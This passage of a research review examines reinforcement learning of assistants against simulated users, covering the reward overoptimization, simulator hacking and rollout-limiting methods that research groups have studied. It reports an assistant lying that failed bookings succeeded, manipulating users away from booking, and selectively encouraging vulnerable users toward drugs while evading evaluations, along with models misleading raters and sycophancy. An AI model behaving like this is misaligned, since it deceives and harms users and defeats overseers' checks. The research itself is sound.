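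In a follow-up, Aouad and colleagues study how far a developer should optimize with a given amount of data. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly with $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model fit this well. Because of the logarithm, a thousand times as much data supports only about 6.9 more nats of divergence. Both studies score single answers, and whether a similar law holds for simulated users is an open question.

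Unrealistic reactions by the simulator are harder to spot in a transcript. Suppose the assistant learns to end each draft of the boiler letter with "Please confirm that this meets your needs", and the simulated tenant confirms every time and leaves. A person reading the transcript would agree that the tenant seems satisfied. The error shows only when a real tenant receives the same message and ignores it. LOGIGEN, an agent-training project, calls this simulator hacking.

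A more faithful simulator doesn't help if the assistant is exploiting something true about people. The standard demonstration is two years old and used small models. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one task, the user wants to make a booking, such as a flight, and a booking tool the user can't see returns an error. Simulated users tended to give bad feedback when the assistant admitted the error, and the assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

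A real traveler would be just as pleased until the trip, so making the simulated traveler more lifelike would not reduce the incentive to lie. Basing the reward on whether a booking exists would remove that incentive.

When Williams and colleagues used another model to screen out harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings. But it then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by bringing up the weather at the destination.

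In a second task, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a few rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when those few made up only 2% of users, the assistant learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate answers. Tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. An assistant could presumably exploit a simulator's errors in the same way, misbehaving only with the personas that reward it, so that the average transcript looks normal.

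Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, so they didn't test whether real people share these weaknesses. It's very plausible that they do for the hidden booking error, since nobody can object to something they can't see. It's less plausible for a task in which simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and had a good experience if they did. The team calls that setup unrealistic, and an assistant that does well on it is partly exploiting the simulator.

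Evidence from real people has since made the concern more credible. Williams and colleagues cite a separate 2024 study in which training on human feedback made models better at misleading the people who rated them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. The company partly blamed a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Those ratings came from real users, so simulator error can't have been the cause.

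A developer can test which cause is responsible. If people who read the simulated transcripts disagree with the scores, the judge is at fault. If they agree with the scores, but real users in the same conversations react differently, the simulator is at fault. If real users react just as the simulator predicted but are worse off a week later, the assistant has found a human weakness. A study that collects ratings only at the end of a conversation will miss this last problem.

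### How much is there to exploit?

Lin and Tomlin (2025) argue in *User Simulators Bridge RL with Real-World Interaction* that reinforcement learning "will put optimization pressure on any unrealistic features of the user simulator". If an odd message makes the simulated user cooperate, they expect training at sufficient scale to discover it, even if real people would never cooperate in response.

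Most of their examples are less exotic. A language model playing a beginner in linear algebra understands every explanation at once and may go on to prove a graduate-level theorem. A simulated patient volunteers every symptom in its prompt. A simulated shopper accepts the first reasonable espresso machine because it won't have to clean it. They conclude that an assistant trained with such users doesn't learn to explain, to ask questions, or to find out what someone really wants.

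These examples are mostly about lessons the assistant never learns. If every explanation satisfies the simulated student, good and bad explanations earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor either. The tutor might not get any worse. A strange message that forces agreement is more dangerous, because it earns extra reward and so becomes more frequent. Lin and Tomlin's argument about the missing lessons is persuasive, because these follow directly from the simulator's behavior. Their claim about strange messages is a prediction, and their essay reports no training run that tests it. They also write mainly about role-playing simulators. A learned simulator may be harder to satisfy, but it has its own gaps wherever the logs contain little data.

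However, a real training run is limited in length. Over the roughly 100,000 conversations of Suh and colleagues' full run, a trick that the starting assistant would use once in 10,000 conversations would turn up about ten times if its frequency never changed. A trick it would use once in a million would probably never turn up, so training couldn't reward it. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the gold score improved before it declined, so a run that ends early enough keeps the improvement. A stronger policy didn't make matters worse in those tests either. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same divergence, though both are tiny by current standards.

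Training the simulator on broader data also helps. In the example with 100 strategies of varying quality, suppose broader data reduced the errors on the ten unfamiliar strategies from 3 to 1, still twice as large as the errors on the familiar ones. Choosing by score from all 100 would then bring a real improvement of about 2.1, nearly as much as the 2.2 from choosing among only the familiar ones. Lin and Tomlin suggest that "partial models", which get the important behaviors right for a particular task, may be enough.

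But training can develop a trick gradually. If a slightly overconfident answer earns slightly more reward than an honest one, training makes overconfidence more common, which makes still bolder answers more likely to be sampled. Williams and colleagues started from a safety-trained model that almost never behaved badly in most of their tasks, and their method explored only by random sampling. Harmful behavior still appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued.

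That is a serious objection to relying on short runs, but Williams and colleagues picked tasks where they expected trouble, and most of the simulated users in those tasks rewarded bad behavior from the start. Their conversations were also only one or two turns long. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and did not produce significantly more harm. Their experiment therefore shows how quickly an assistant can find a large error close to its starting behavior. It gives much less reason to expect an assistant to find an error that takes several turns to set up, although compounding error would make a simulator least reliable in those longer conversations.

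## What happened when assistants were trained against simulated users?

Suh and colleagues ran the most informative experiment so far. They trained copies of one assistant against different simulators and had people compare the results. In writing tasks, people preferred the assistant trained against a learned simulator to the untrained one, but they showed no preference between the untrained assistant and the one trained against a role-playing simulator. Yet both kinds of training had raised the simulated score by about 20 points out of 100. The more recent experiments by other teams tested the trained assistants only with models playing the user, so their results are harder to interpret.

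### Four simulators, one assistant

Suh and colleagues built all four simulators from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Three are role-playing simulators. The plain one gets a summary of the user's goal and writes every user message. The second starts from a real person's opening message and writes the rest. The third does the same but varies its persona between conversations, for example by being impatient or typing carelessly. The learned simulator also starts from real openings, but it was fine-tuned on about 269,000 WildChat conversations. The assistant in the main experiments was a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The judges, scoring instructions and training algorithm stayed the same throughout.

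One test used WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 difficult conversations held back from the WildChat release. Each assistant wrote only the last reply in each conversation, and the earlier turns were real. Three judge models not used in training then checked the reply against a list of about 11 requirements. The last column shows how often an assistant met more requirements than the untrained one, with ties counted as half a win.

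| Trained against | Requirements met | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 51.1% | – |
| Plain role-playing simulator | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-playing, real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-playing, real openings and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Learned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |

This test uses no simulated users, so a simulator's errors can't directly inflate the scores. The assistant trained with the learned simulator scored 7.9 points higher than the one trained with the plain role-playing simulator. Starting the role-played conversations with real openings closed 3.0 points of that gap, and adding personas closed another 1.1, leaving 3.8. A good part of the gap therefore comes from how the training conversations begin, before the simulator writes anything.

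The team trained only one assistant per simulator at this size, so luck in training could explain some of the differences. But the order was the same when they repeated the comparison with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant.

The learned simulator's advantage over plain role-playing also varied by task. It was largest in creative writing (12.9 points), role-play requests (11.8) and editing (10.2). There was no significant difference in maths and coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that performance on those tasks depends mainly on whether the assistant can solve the problem, and less on how it deals with the user.

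### What people preferred

The 283 participants each got a writing task (a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement), picked a topic and wrote at least five messages. After each message, they saw replies from two unlabeled assistants side by side, chose one and explained why. The conversation then continued from the chosen reply. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants.

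With ties again counting as half a win, the assistant trained against the learned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant (95% interval 54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% with the assistant trained against the plain role-playing simulator (53.4% to 61.1%). The assistant trained against the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained one (46.5% to 54.9%), which is statistically indistinguishable from 50%.

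Participants often described the assistant trained against the learned simulator as personal and attentive to context, though some found its responses too long or too literary. They liked the other trained assistant's complete drafts but complained that it was stiff and used too many bullet points.

A 58% win rate is a modest but real improvement, and it's the best evidence that training against a learned simulator can help actual users. The reason for the improvement is less clear. The learned simulator started from real opening messages, while the role-playing simulator in this study was the plain one, which wrote its own. The study with people therefore can't separate the effect of real openings, which alone made a noticeable difference on WildBench, from the effect of more realistic reactions later on, where distributional shift would matter. Writing is also the kind of task in which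 the learned simulator had done best on WildBench.

Because each conversation continued from the preferred reply, both assistants soon had to answer histories that the other had partly written. Each comparison was fair because both assistants saw the same history, but nobody had a whole conversation with a single assistant. If one assistant tended to mislead users over several turns, the other assistant's replies would have partly hidden the problem.

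Any errors the learned simulator made as the assistant changed didn't cancel the benefit of training. But Suh and colleagues didn't measure those errors, and a simulator that stayed accurate might have produced a much better assistant. They also showed people only the final assistant, chosen when the simulated reward levelled off. An earlier version might have done better with people, just as earlier versions had higher gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Training conversations were also capped at five exchanges, which left few turns for errors to compound.

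### Testing an assistant with another simulator

Because developers can't recruit hundreds of people for every training run, Suh and colleagues propose a cheaper check, cross-simulator evaluation, in which the trained assistant talks to simulators it didn't train with. One was a second learned simulator, used only for testing and fitted to about 225,000 later WildChat conversations. Most people in the collection those conversations came from were talking to GPT-4o or GPT-4.1-mini.

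The table gives the average judge score out of 100. Scores are comparable only within a row, because some simulated users are easier to please than others.

| Tested with | Untrained | Plain role-play | Role-play, real openings | Role-play, personas | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play, real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
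| Role-play, personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Learned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second learned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained against the learned simulator has the highest score in every row, including those for role-playing simulators it had not trained against. Training against plain role-play raised the score by 20.0 points with the simulator used in training, but only by about 12 points with either learned simulator.

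Cross-simulator evaluation correctly identified the best of the three assistants that people tried, but it also showed a 12-point gain for an assistant in which people saw no improvement. The judges may partly explain this gain. They appear to be the same two models that supplied the reward in training, so an assistant that had learned what those models score highly would do well with any simulated user.

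The assistant trained with the learned simulator gained 21.6 points with that simulator and 21.7 with the second learned simulator (last two rows). If it had mostly learned to exploit quirks of the simulator it trained with, we would expect a smaller gain with the second one. So it probably didn't, unless the two simulators share those quirks.

The two learned simulators, though, share a base model and a fine-tuning method, and both were trained on data from the same website's users. If both invented a tidy answer whenever an assistant asked an unusual question, an assistant that had learned to ask such questions would do equally well with both, and cross-testing would not detect the problem. Cross-testing is more demanding when the simulators work differently. In Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues' early flight-booking experiment, the strategy trained against the bigram model lost about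 half its score when it was tested with a more elaborate user model. The role-playing simulators in Suh and colleagues' table provide some of that variety, although they share the base model too.

### Does the gap grow with the conversation?

Suh and colleagues also looked at whether unfamiliar users hurt an assistant's performance more in longer conversations. They compared the assistant trained against the learned simulator with the one trained against role-play with real openings. When the role-playing simulator was the user, the gap between their scores was roughly the same at every length. When the learned simulator was the user, both assistants scored lower in longer conversations, but the score of the one trained on role-play fell faster, so the gap widened.

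The team plausibly compares this to compounding error. An assistant accustomed to cooperative users handles a vague follow-up badly, which leads to another message it isn't prepared for. This differs from drift in the simulator because the assistant is the one facing unfamiliar conversation histories.

The comparison is also hard to interpret because each point averages the scores of all conversations of a given length, rather than tracking the same conversations turn by turn. An assistant that satisfies easy users quickly will have mostly difficult users in its five-exchange group. Two assistants can therefore have different mixes of users at the same length, which could widen or narrow the gap between their scores.

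The human study avoids this problem because everyone wrote at least five messages. The win rate of the assistant trained against the learned simulator also tended to rise from turn to turn in that study. But there were only about 90 choices per turn, so each rate is uncertain by up to about ten percentage points either way.

### Bigger simulators

Using larger models for role-playing simulators made little difference to the assistants trained with them. Suh and colleagues rebuilt their best role-playing simulator, which used personas, on newer Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The resulting assistants met 57.5% and 59.2% of WildBench's requirements, compared with 57.7% for the assistant trained with the original simulator, and neither change was statistically significant.

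Larger learned simulators produced better assistants. Assistants trained against simulators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the requirements, respectively. In a direct comparison, the improvement from 14 to 32 billion was significant, but the improvement from 7 to 14 billion wasn't. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact pattern may not be reliable.

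Perplexity on held-out logs fell from 4.85 to 4.22 and then to 4.01 as the simulators grew. The larger improvement in perplexity came with the smaller improvement in the assistant. The 32-billion-parameter simulator may handle unfamiliar histories better, which perplexity on logs wouldn't measure. Or it might imitate familiar users in some way that matters more to training. Suh and colleagues favor the explanation that larger models capture real users' behavior better, but their data don't show which explanation is right.

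The researchers also compared simulated and real messages on nine measures, including length, typing errors and when the user stops. Simulators that were more realistic in message length, meaning and stopping tended to produce better assistants, while realism in word length or capitalization had no clear relation to the results. The largest difference was in stopping, because the role-playing simulators almost never ended a conversation. All nine measures used recorded histories, so they can't show whether the simulator remained realistic during training.

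### Training without a simulator

Training the assistant on recorded histories avoids simulator error altogether. The assistant writes one reply to a real history, the judges score it, and no simulated user responds. Suh and colleagues tried this with the same judges and algorithm. On WildBench, the resulting assistant met 61.0% of the requirements, compared with 61.5% for the assistant trained against the learned simulator, and won 49.3% of direct comparisons between the two. It beat the assistants trained against each of the three role-playing simulators.

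Suh and colleagues point out that WildBench suits this method particularly well because it also tests a single reply to a recorded history. In full simulated conversations, the assistant trained against the learned simulator was ahead by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100 with all five simulators. Those margins are small, and people never compared the two assistants.

This weakens the practical case for learned simulators more than the headline result suggests. In the human study, training against a learned simulator beat both no further training and training against a plain role-playing simulator, but the study doesn't show that simulated conversations beat the simpler method of training on single replies. In principle they should when a reply helps only later, as the three questions about the boiler might. Training on single replies gives the assistant no credit for information that improves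 a letter two turns later. It also uses histories written with old assistants, so the trained assistant may encounter unfamiliar histories in its own conversations.

### A language model in place of the people

Wang and colleagues made the same comparison on two tasks, tutoring a simulated student through maths problems and helping a simulated user edit a document. The assistant was Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. In one condition they prompted Qwen2.5-7B to play the user, and in another they first fine-tuned it on recorded conversations, 1,860 for maths and 16,028 for editing.

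The simulator was fine-tuned on recordings in which a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, played the user and talked to the untrained assistant. None of the recordings contain people, although their paper describes the fine-tuning as grounding the simulator in real human behavior. The fitted simulator therefore imitates a role-playing simulator and is not a learned simulator in the sense used so far.

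Qwen3-235B also simulated the user in the final tests, which had 200 tasks of each kind. The maths score is the percentage of final answers that were correct. The editing score is BLEU, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many short word sequences the finished document shares with a target document. The ± figures are standard deviations over three runs.

| Training | Editing (BLEU) | Maths (% correct) |
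|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 ± 1.5 | 82.3 ± 0.6 |
| Recorded histories, no simulator | 33.8 ± 1.8 | 85.0 ± 0.0 |
| Unfitted simulator | 26.1 ± 1.2 | 89.3 ± 3.4 |
| Fitted simulator | 34.6 ± 1.0 | 91.5 ± 1.3 |

The clearest result was in editing, where training against the unfitted simulator left the assistant 6.1 points worse than no training at all. Its average output also grew from about 2,500 tokens to 4,000. Training and testing both scored the assistant by BLEU against the target document, so a biased judge can't be the cause. Either the assistant learned habits that worked only with the unfitted simulator, or the training run failed for some more ordinary reason.

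Wang and colleagues favor the former explanation. They write that unfitted simulators accept flawed work and reveal the target, which is in their prompt. An assistant could exploit that, for instance by getting the simulated user to paste in passages of the finished document. But the paper's case studies cover only maths, and it doesn't report the reward during this training run, so we can't tell whether the simulated reward rose while the test score fell.

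In maths, by contrast, training against the unfitted simulator improved the assistant by 7.0 points over no training. Fitting the simulator added only 2.2 points more, or four or five problems out of 200, which is less than the run-to-run variation. This agrees with Suh and colleagues' finding that the choice of simulator hardly affects maths performance.

In the case studies from one trial, the assistant trained against the fitted simulator solved 29 problems that the untrained assistant had failed. Wang and colleagues attributed 62% of these improvements to the assistant solving the problem directly, in fewer turns. The student's replies may have mattered little in those cases because the assistant got the answer right at once.

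The fitted simulator had an unfair advantage over the unfitted one because it was trained to imitate the model that played the user in the test. The test was independent of the fitted simulator only in that the two used separate models, although Wang and colleagues describe it as independent of the training simulator. Even with this advantage, training against the fitted simulator did not give clearly better editing results than training on recorded histories (34.6 compared with 33.8).

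The experiment is useful as a small-scale model of the whole problem, with Qwen3-235B standing in for real users. A simulator learned from logs of Qwen3-235B talking to an old assistant. The assistant then trained with this simulator for roughly 80,000 conversations in maths and 160,000 in editing, and was tested with Qwen3-235B again. It did better than before in maths and at least no worse in editing, so any drift in the simulator wasn't severe enough to spoil the training.

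The same might not hold for people, who are probably harder to imitate than a prompted model, whose messages tend to be more predictable. But researchers can query a stand-in as often as they like, so at every training step they could compare its next message with the fitted simulator's, given the same history. Wang and colleagues don't report such a comparison, although they list as a limitation that a fast-changing assistant can produce histories unfamiliar to their simulator.

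### When a database decides the reward

A simulated customer who is too easily satisfied does less damage if the agent isn't rewarded for satisfying it. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents this way in *LOGIGEN*. Each task starts with a database, such as a list of bookings, and the agent succeeds only if the database ends up in exactly the right state. Rewards during the task depend on how much closer each action brings the database to that state, with a penalty for actions that break the rules.

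DeepSeek-V3.2, a general model, was prompted to play the customer. An agent with 8 billion parameters first trained on about 3,000 successful example conversations and reached a 53.5% success rate on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, its success rate rose to 71.8%. An agent with 32 billion parameters went from 62.7% to 79.5%.

The τ²-bench tasks were new to the agents, but DeepSeek-V3.2 simulated the customer in both training and testing. These results therefore can't show whether the agents had learned to serve customers in general or had partly adapted to this simulator. A database check rules out rewards for false claims, but a simulator can still make the job too easy by giving information that a person would have left out. Zeng and colleagues treat "user simulator hacking" as a separate issue from the reward.

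It is also unclear how much the simulated conversations added. When the team trained the smaller agent on 20,000 successful examples instead of using reinforcement learning, it reached 72.1%. The reinforcement-learning version scored 5.4 points higher on retail tasks but 6.8 points lower on airline tasks. For the larger agent, reinforcement learning scored two points higher overall.

### Which results involved people?

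Training with an imitation of people and then testing with real ones predates these assistants. Suh and colleagues build on a 2019 experiment by Micah Carroll and colleagues with Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. An agent trained alongside a model that imitated human players could coordinate with actual people. Agents trained only with one another can develop their own conventions, which fail when a person joins in. This is encouraging for assistants, but the game has a small, fixed set of moves, whereas an assistant can take a conversation in almost any direction.

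The table sorts the main results by what the simulator was based on and whether people took part in the test.

| Simulator used in training | Tested with people | Tested without people |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to people's behavior | Suh and colleagues: 58.1% wins over the untrained assistant. Overcooked: the agent coordinated with people. | Suh and colleagues: 68.4% wins on WildBench. Flight booking: the strategy trained on the bigram model lost about half its score with another user model. |
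| Fitted to another model's messages | None | Wang and colleagues: maths up 9.2 points, editing up 2.4. |
| Role-playing | Suh and colleagues: 50.6% wins over the untrained assistant. | Suh and colleagues: 55.4% to 61.3% wins on WildBench. Wang and colleagues: maths up 7.0 points, editing down 6.1. Zeng and colleagues: success up 18.3 points for the smaller agent and 16.8 for the larger, with the training simulator as the customer. |

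For language assistants, all the results in the column for people come from one study of writing tasks, in which one assistant was trained against each kind of simulator.

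## Can limits on the assistant and the rollouts contain the error?

A developer can also leave the simulator as it is and rely on it less. They can run it for fewer turns, discount rewards where its predictions look doubtful, or stop the assistant from moving far from the behavior in the logs. Most of these methods, and most of the evidence for them, come from robotics. Each has a drawback, usually that the assistant doesn't learn some good behavior.

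### Short rollouts from real histories

Short rollouts leave a simulator's errors little time to compound. In Richard Sutton's Dyna (1990), the agent acts in the real environment and records what happens. Between real steps, it goes back to a recorded state, uses the model to predict only one step from there, and learns from the prediction as if it had happened.

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) extended this to $k$ steps. Its algorithm, MBPO (model-based policy optimization), fits a model to all the real data so far and acts in the real environment to collect more. It then picks recorded states at random, simulates $k$ steps from each with the current policy, and updates the policy on the simulated steps. The equivalent in conversation is to cut a recorded chat at some turn, let the new assistant reply, and simulate the next $k$ user messages.

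Their bound shows what the choice of $k$ trades off. Let $J_{\text{branch}}$ be the return when the old policy acts up to the cut and the new policy then runs in the model for $k$ steps. Then

$$J(\pi) \ge J_{\text{branch}}(\pi) - 2R_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^{k+1}\varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + \frac{k\,\varepsilon_{m'}}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

Here $\varepsilon_\pi$ is the largest distance between the old and new policies at any state, and $\varepsilon_{m'}$ is the model's one-step error on the states the new policy visits. Both are total variation distances, which range from 0 to 1 and are half the distance used for $\delta$. The first two terms account for the error from using the old policy to produce the opening. One covers the states that policy leads to, and the other covers the actions it takes there. Both shrink as $k$ grows. The third term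 accounts for the model's errors and grows with every simulated step.

The first two terms add up to $\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)^2$, so the bound improves with another simulated step as long as

$$\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi > \varepsilon_{m'}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon_\pi = 0.1$, the best rollout length is 7 steps if the model's error is 0.05 and 3 steps if it is 0.08. If the error is 0.1 or more, the best choice under the bound is not to use the model at all. The bound guarantees nothing useful here, because even at the best length it allows a shortfall of 16.6 $R_{\max}$, which is more than the largest possible total reward of 10 $R_{\max}$. It is more useful for choosing the length.

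$\varepsilon_{m'}$ is unknown because the data come from the old policy. In a first version of the bound, Janner and colleagues replaced it with its worst case, $\varepsilon_m + 2\varepsilon_\pi$, where $\varepsilon_m$ is the error on the old policy's data. This sum is always larger than $\varepsilon_\pi$, so the best rollout length is always zero.

They therefore measured how fast the error rises in practice. They fitted a model to one policy's data, kept training the policy without refitting the model, and tested the model on each intermediate policy. The error grew as the policy moved away from the data, but more slowly when the model had more data. So extra data from the old policy reduced the error both on that policy's own states and on those of similar policies. If the error starts at 0.02 and rises by 0.3 for each unit of $\varepsilon_\pi$, it reaches 0.05 in the example above, and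 seven steps are worthwhile. This measurement is missing for conversation, where a developer could use it to decide how many turns to simulate.

On simulated robots, short rollouts worked very well. With MBPO, a four-legged robot performed as well after 300,000 real steps as it did after 3 million with a strong method that used no model. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for effective learning. Janner and colleagues also looked for model exploitation, and found that Hopper's returns in the model closely tracked its real returns and that across the tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return.

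Two differences make this less reassuring for assistants. First, MBPO keeps recording new data with the current policy, so some of its starting states always come from recent versions of that policy. A developer with a fixed set of logs starts every rollout from a history that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 helped to write, however much the new assistant has changed. Second, the robots' tasks last 1,000 steps, so even the 15-step rollouts cover only 1.5% of a task, whereas two turns cover 40% of a five-turn conversation.

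### CollabLLM looks two turns ahead

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama assistant with short simulated continuations. For each candidate reply, the method runs three simulations in which GPT-4o-mini role-plays the user for up to $w$ further turns, then averages the scores of the resulting conversations. Each score combines task success with a judge's rating of how interactive the assistant was, minus a penalty for length.

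One of the paper's examples shows the benefit of looking ahead. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. Reply A writes the code at once and guesses at the user's preferences, while reply B asks about them first. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred A. Both replies scored zero on task success, because A's code was wrong and B contained none. With a window of two or three turns, B scored far higher, because the simulated user had time to answer and the assistant could then write correct code.

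On document editing, Wu and colleagues compared rewards computed over windows of one, two and three future turns with rewards that don't look ahead. Longer windows generally produced better documents in fewer tokens, and the team chose two turns as a compromise between performance and computation. But this comparison is little evidence about simulator error. GPT-4o-mini played the user in both training and testing, so a habit that works only on GPT-4o-mini would count as an improvement, and a longer window gives the assistant more opportunity to learn such habits.

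The team also ran a study with 201 people, who each wrote a document over at least eight turns with one of three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained assistant than with the untrained one, and people finished 10.4% sooner. Training with a role-playing simulator worked much better here than in Suh and colleagues' study, where the win rate was 50.6%. The short window may have helped, but people tried only the two-turn version, so we can't tell from this study. Some of the gain may also come from imitating a stronger model, because GPT-4o wrote the assistant's replies in the conversations used for the first stage of training.

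CollabLLM also adopts only part of MBPO's method, using short rollouts but not starting them from real histories. It builds each training conversation turn by turn, adding the best-scoring reply and the simulated user's response, so by the fifth turn the history contains several simulated messages. In Suh and colleagues' experiments, the role-playing simulator with real openings combines a real start with a full-length rollout. Their training on recorded histories, with no simulator, corresponds to $k=0$, and on WildBench it came within half a point of full rollouts with the learned simulator. One or two simulated turns from a recorded history would fall between these two setups.

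Shortening the rollout window can't prevent an error in the simulator's first message. CollabLLM prompts the simulated user to provide the necessary information whenever the assistant asks for clarification, which real users often don't do. Wu and colleagues trained the assistant on coding tasks, then tested it on ambiguous and unambiguous questions. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16.3% before training, but also on 27.7% of the unambiguous ones, up from 9.6%. Its accuracy at deciding whether to ask, averaged over the two groups, still rose from 53.3% to 62.6%.

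A simulated user who always answers would encourage this kind of over-asking. The judge's instructions may also contribute, since they reserve the top interactivity score for assistants that ask all relevant questions. One participant in the human study complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given.

### What a short window can't see

Suppose the assistant helping the tenant with the broken boiler asks its three questions one at a time. After the first question, a two-turn window covers the tenant's answer, the second question, another answer and the third question, so it ends one turn before the letter. A letter written at once scores 0.5 and the informed letter would score 0.8, but asking the first question scores 0 within the window, so training discourages it. The same would happen with a three-turn window and a question that improves the result only after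 four turns. An assistant trained this way may learn to put all its questions into one message so that the letter falls within the window, whether or not tenants prefer that.

MBPO doesn't have this problem to the same degree because it also trains a critic, a model that estimates the reward still to come after the rollout ends. Feinberg, Wan and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Based Value Expansion for Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, write the combined estimate as

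$$\hat r_0 + \gamma\,\hat r_1 + \cdots + \gamma^{H-1}\,\hat r_{H-1} + \gamma^H\, V_{\text{critic}}(\hat s_H).$$

The $\hat r$ terms are the rewards simulated over $H$ steps, and $V_{\text{critic}}(\hat s_H)$ is the critic's estimate of the rewards after that. If the model is nearly exact, the critic's squared error shrinks by a factor of about $\gamma^{2H}$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, three simulated steps leave 53% of it and ten leave 12%. The model's own errors add to this, so the best $H$ depends on how accurate the model is. Feinberg and colleagues used ten steps for two simulated robots but only three for a simulated two-legged walker, whose movements their networks predicted poorly.

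They also ran the method with a perfect model, to separate the model's errors from the critic's. Longer horizons kept helping, though by less and less, but only if the critic was also trained on the simulated states. When it was trained on recorded states alone, longer horizons eventually made the robot perform worse. The distributional shift was now in the critic, which was scoring states unlike those it had learned from.

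For an assistant, the critic would predict the final score from an unfinished conversation. A critic trained on logs learns how conversations turned out when the old assistant continued them. If the old assistant seldom followed one good question with two more and a tailored letter, this critic will undervalue the first question. Training the critic on full simulated conversations fixes this, but it requires the long rollouts that the short window was supposed to avoid.

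Results on robots are also mixed. Palenicek, Lutter and Peters (2022) report in *Revisiting Model-based Value Expansion* that these methods perform worse in practice than Dyna-style algorithms that estimate values by looking only one step ahead.

### Letting the length vary

A fixed length is wasteful if the simulator is good at some histories and bad at others. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, train a separate function, $\hat{\mathcal E}(s,h)$, to predict how much model error will accumulate over the next $h$ steps from state $s$. It learns from real transitions, by comparing each predicted next state with the one that followed. The algorithm then averages the value estimates for all horizons up to a maximum, with weights

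$$\omega(h \mid s) \propto \exp\{-\hat{\mathcal E}(s,h)/\tau\}.$$

With $\tau = 0.01$ and predicted errors of 0, 0.01 and 0.03 for zero, one and two steps, the weights are roughly 70%, 26% and 4%.

In their clearest test, an agent looked for a goal in a maze of four rooms. The model was perfect in three rooms and predicted random positions in the fourth. With a fixed horizon of five steps, learning diverged. The adaptive version stopped simulating in the fourth room but continued in the others, and it learned faster than an agent without a model.

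Results were weaker when the agent had to learn the model during training, as it usually does. The adaptive method then did no better than the alternatives until Xiao and colleagues also dropped from the model's training data the half of each batch with the largest predicted errors. Among fixed horizons of one, three and five steps, one step was best on every task.

To use this in conversation, a developer would need to measure the simulator's error at each recorded history, but the logs contain only one person's reply to each. If the simulator writes "make it firmer" and the person wrote "just shorter", the simulator may be wrong, or another user might have sent its reply. The error function would also learn only from logged histories, so its predictions would be least reliable after the new assistant's unusual replies. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) instead sets the rollout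 length by the model's own uncertainty. This removes the need for a real next state to compare against, but it works only if the uncertainty estimate tracks the model's actual error.

### When simulators disagree

Such an estimate usually comes from comparing the models in an ensemble, which should agree where data are plentiful but can differ where data are scarce. PETS, a 2018 method, uses an ensemble to plan a robot's movements. ME-TRPO, from the same year, trains a policy entirely in simulation against several models and uses the policy's performance across those models to limit overtraining. MBPO picks a model from its ensemble at random for each simulated step, so a strategy that works on only one model soon fails.

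An ensemble can also lower the reward directly. MOPO, which Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020 for learning from fixed recordings, replaces the reward $r$ with

$$\tilde r = r - \lambda u,$$

where $u$ is an estimate of the model's error and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. If the penalty is at least as large as the harm the model's errors can do, the penalised return is a lower bound on the real one. MOReL, from the same year, uses a threshold. When the models disagree by more than a set amount, the rollout jumps to a dead-end state with a very low reward, much as in Kearns and Singh's algorithm.

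Suppose a developer runs several simulators on the boiler letter and uses the spread of their scores as $u$. (MOPO works step by step, but scoring whole conversations keeps the example short.)

| Assistant's strategy | Average score $r$ | Spread $u$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the letter at once | 6.0 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Ask three questions first | 7.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 5.3 |
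| Write at once, then press for confirmation | 9.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

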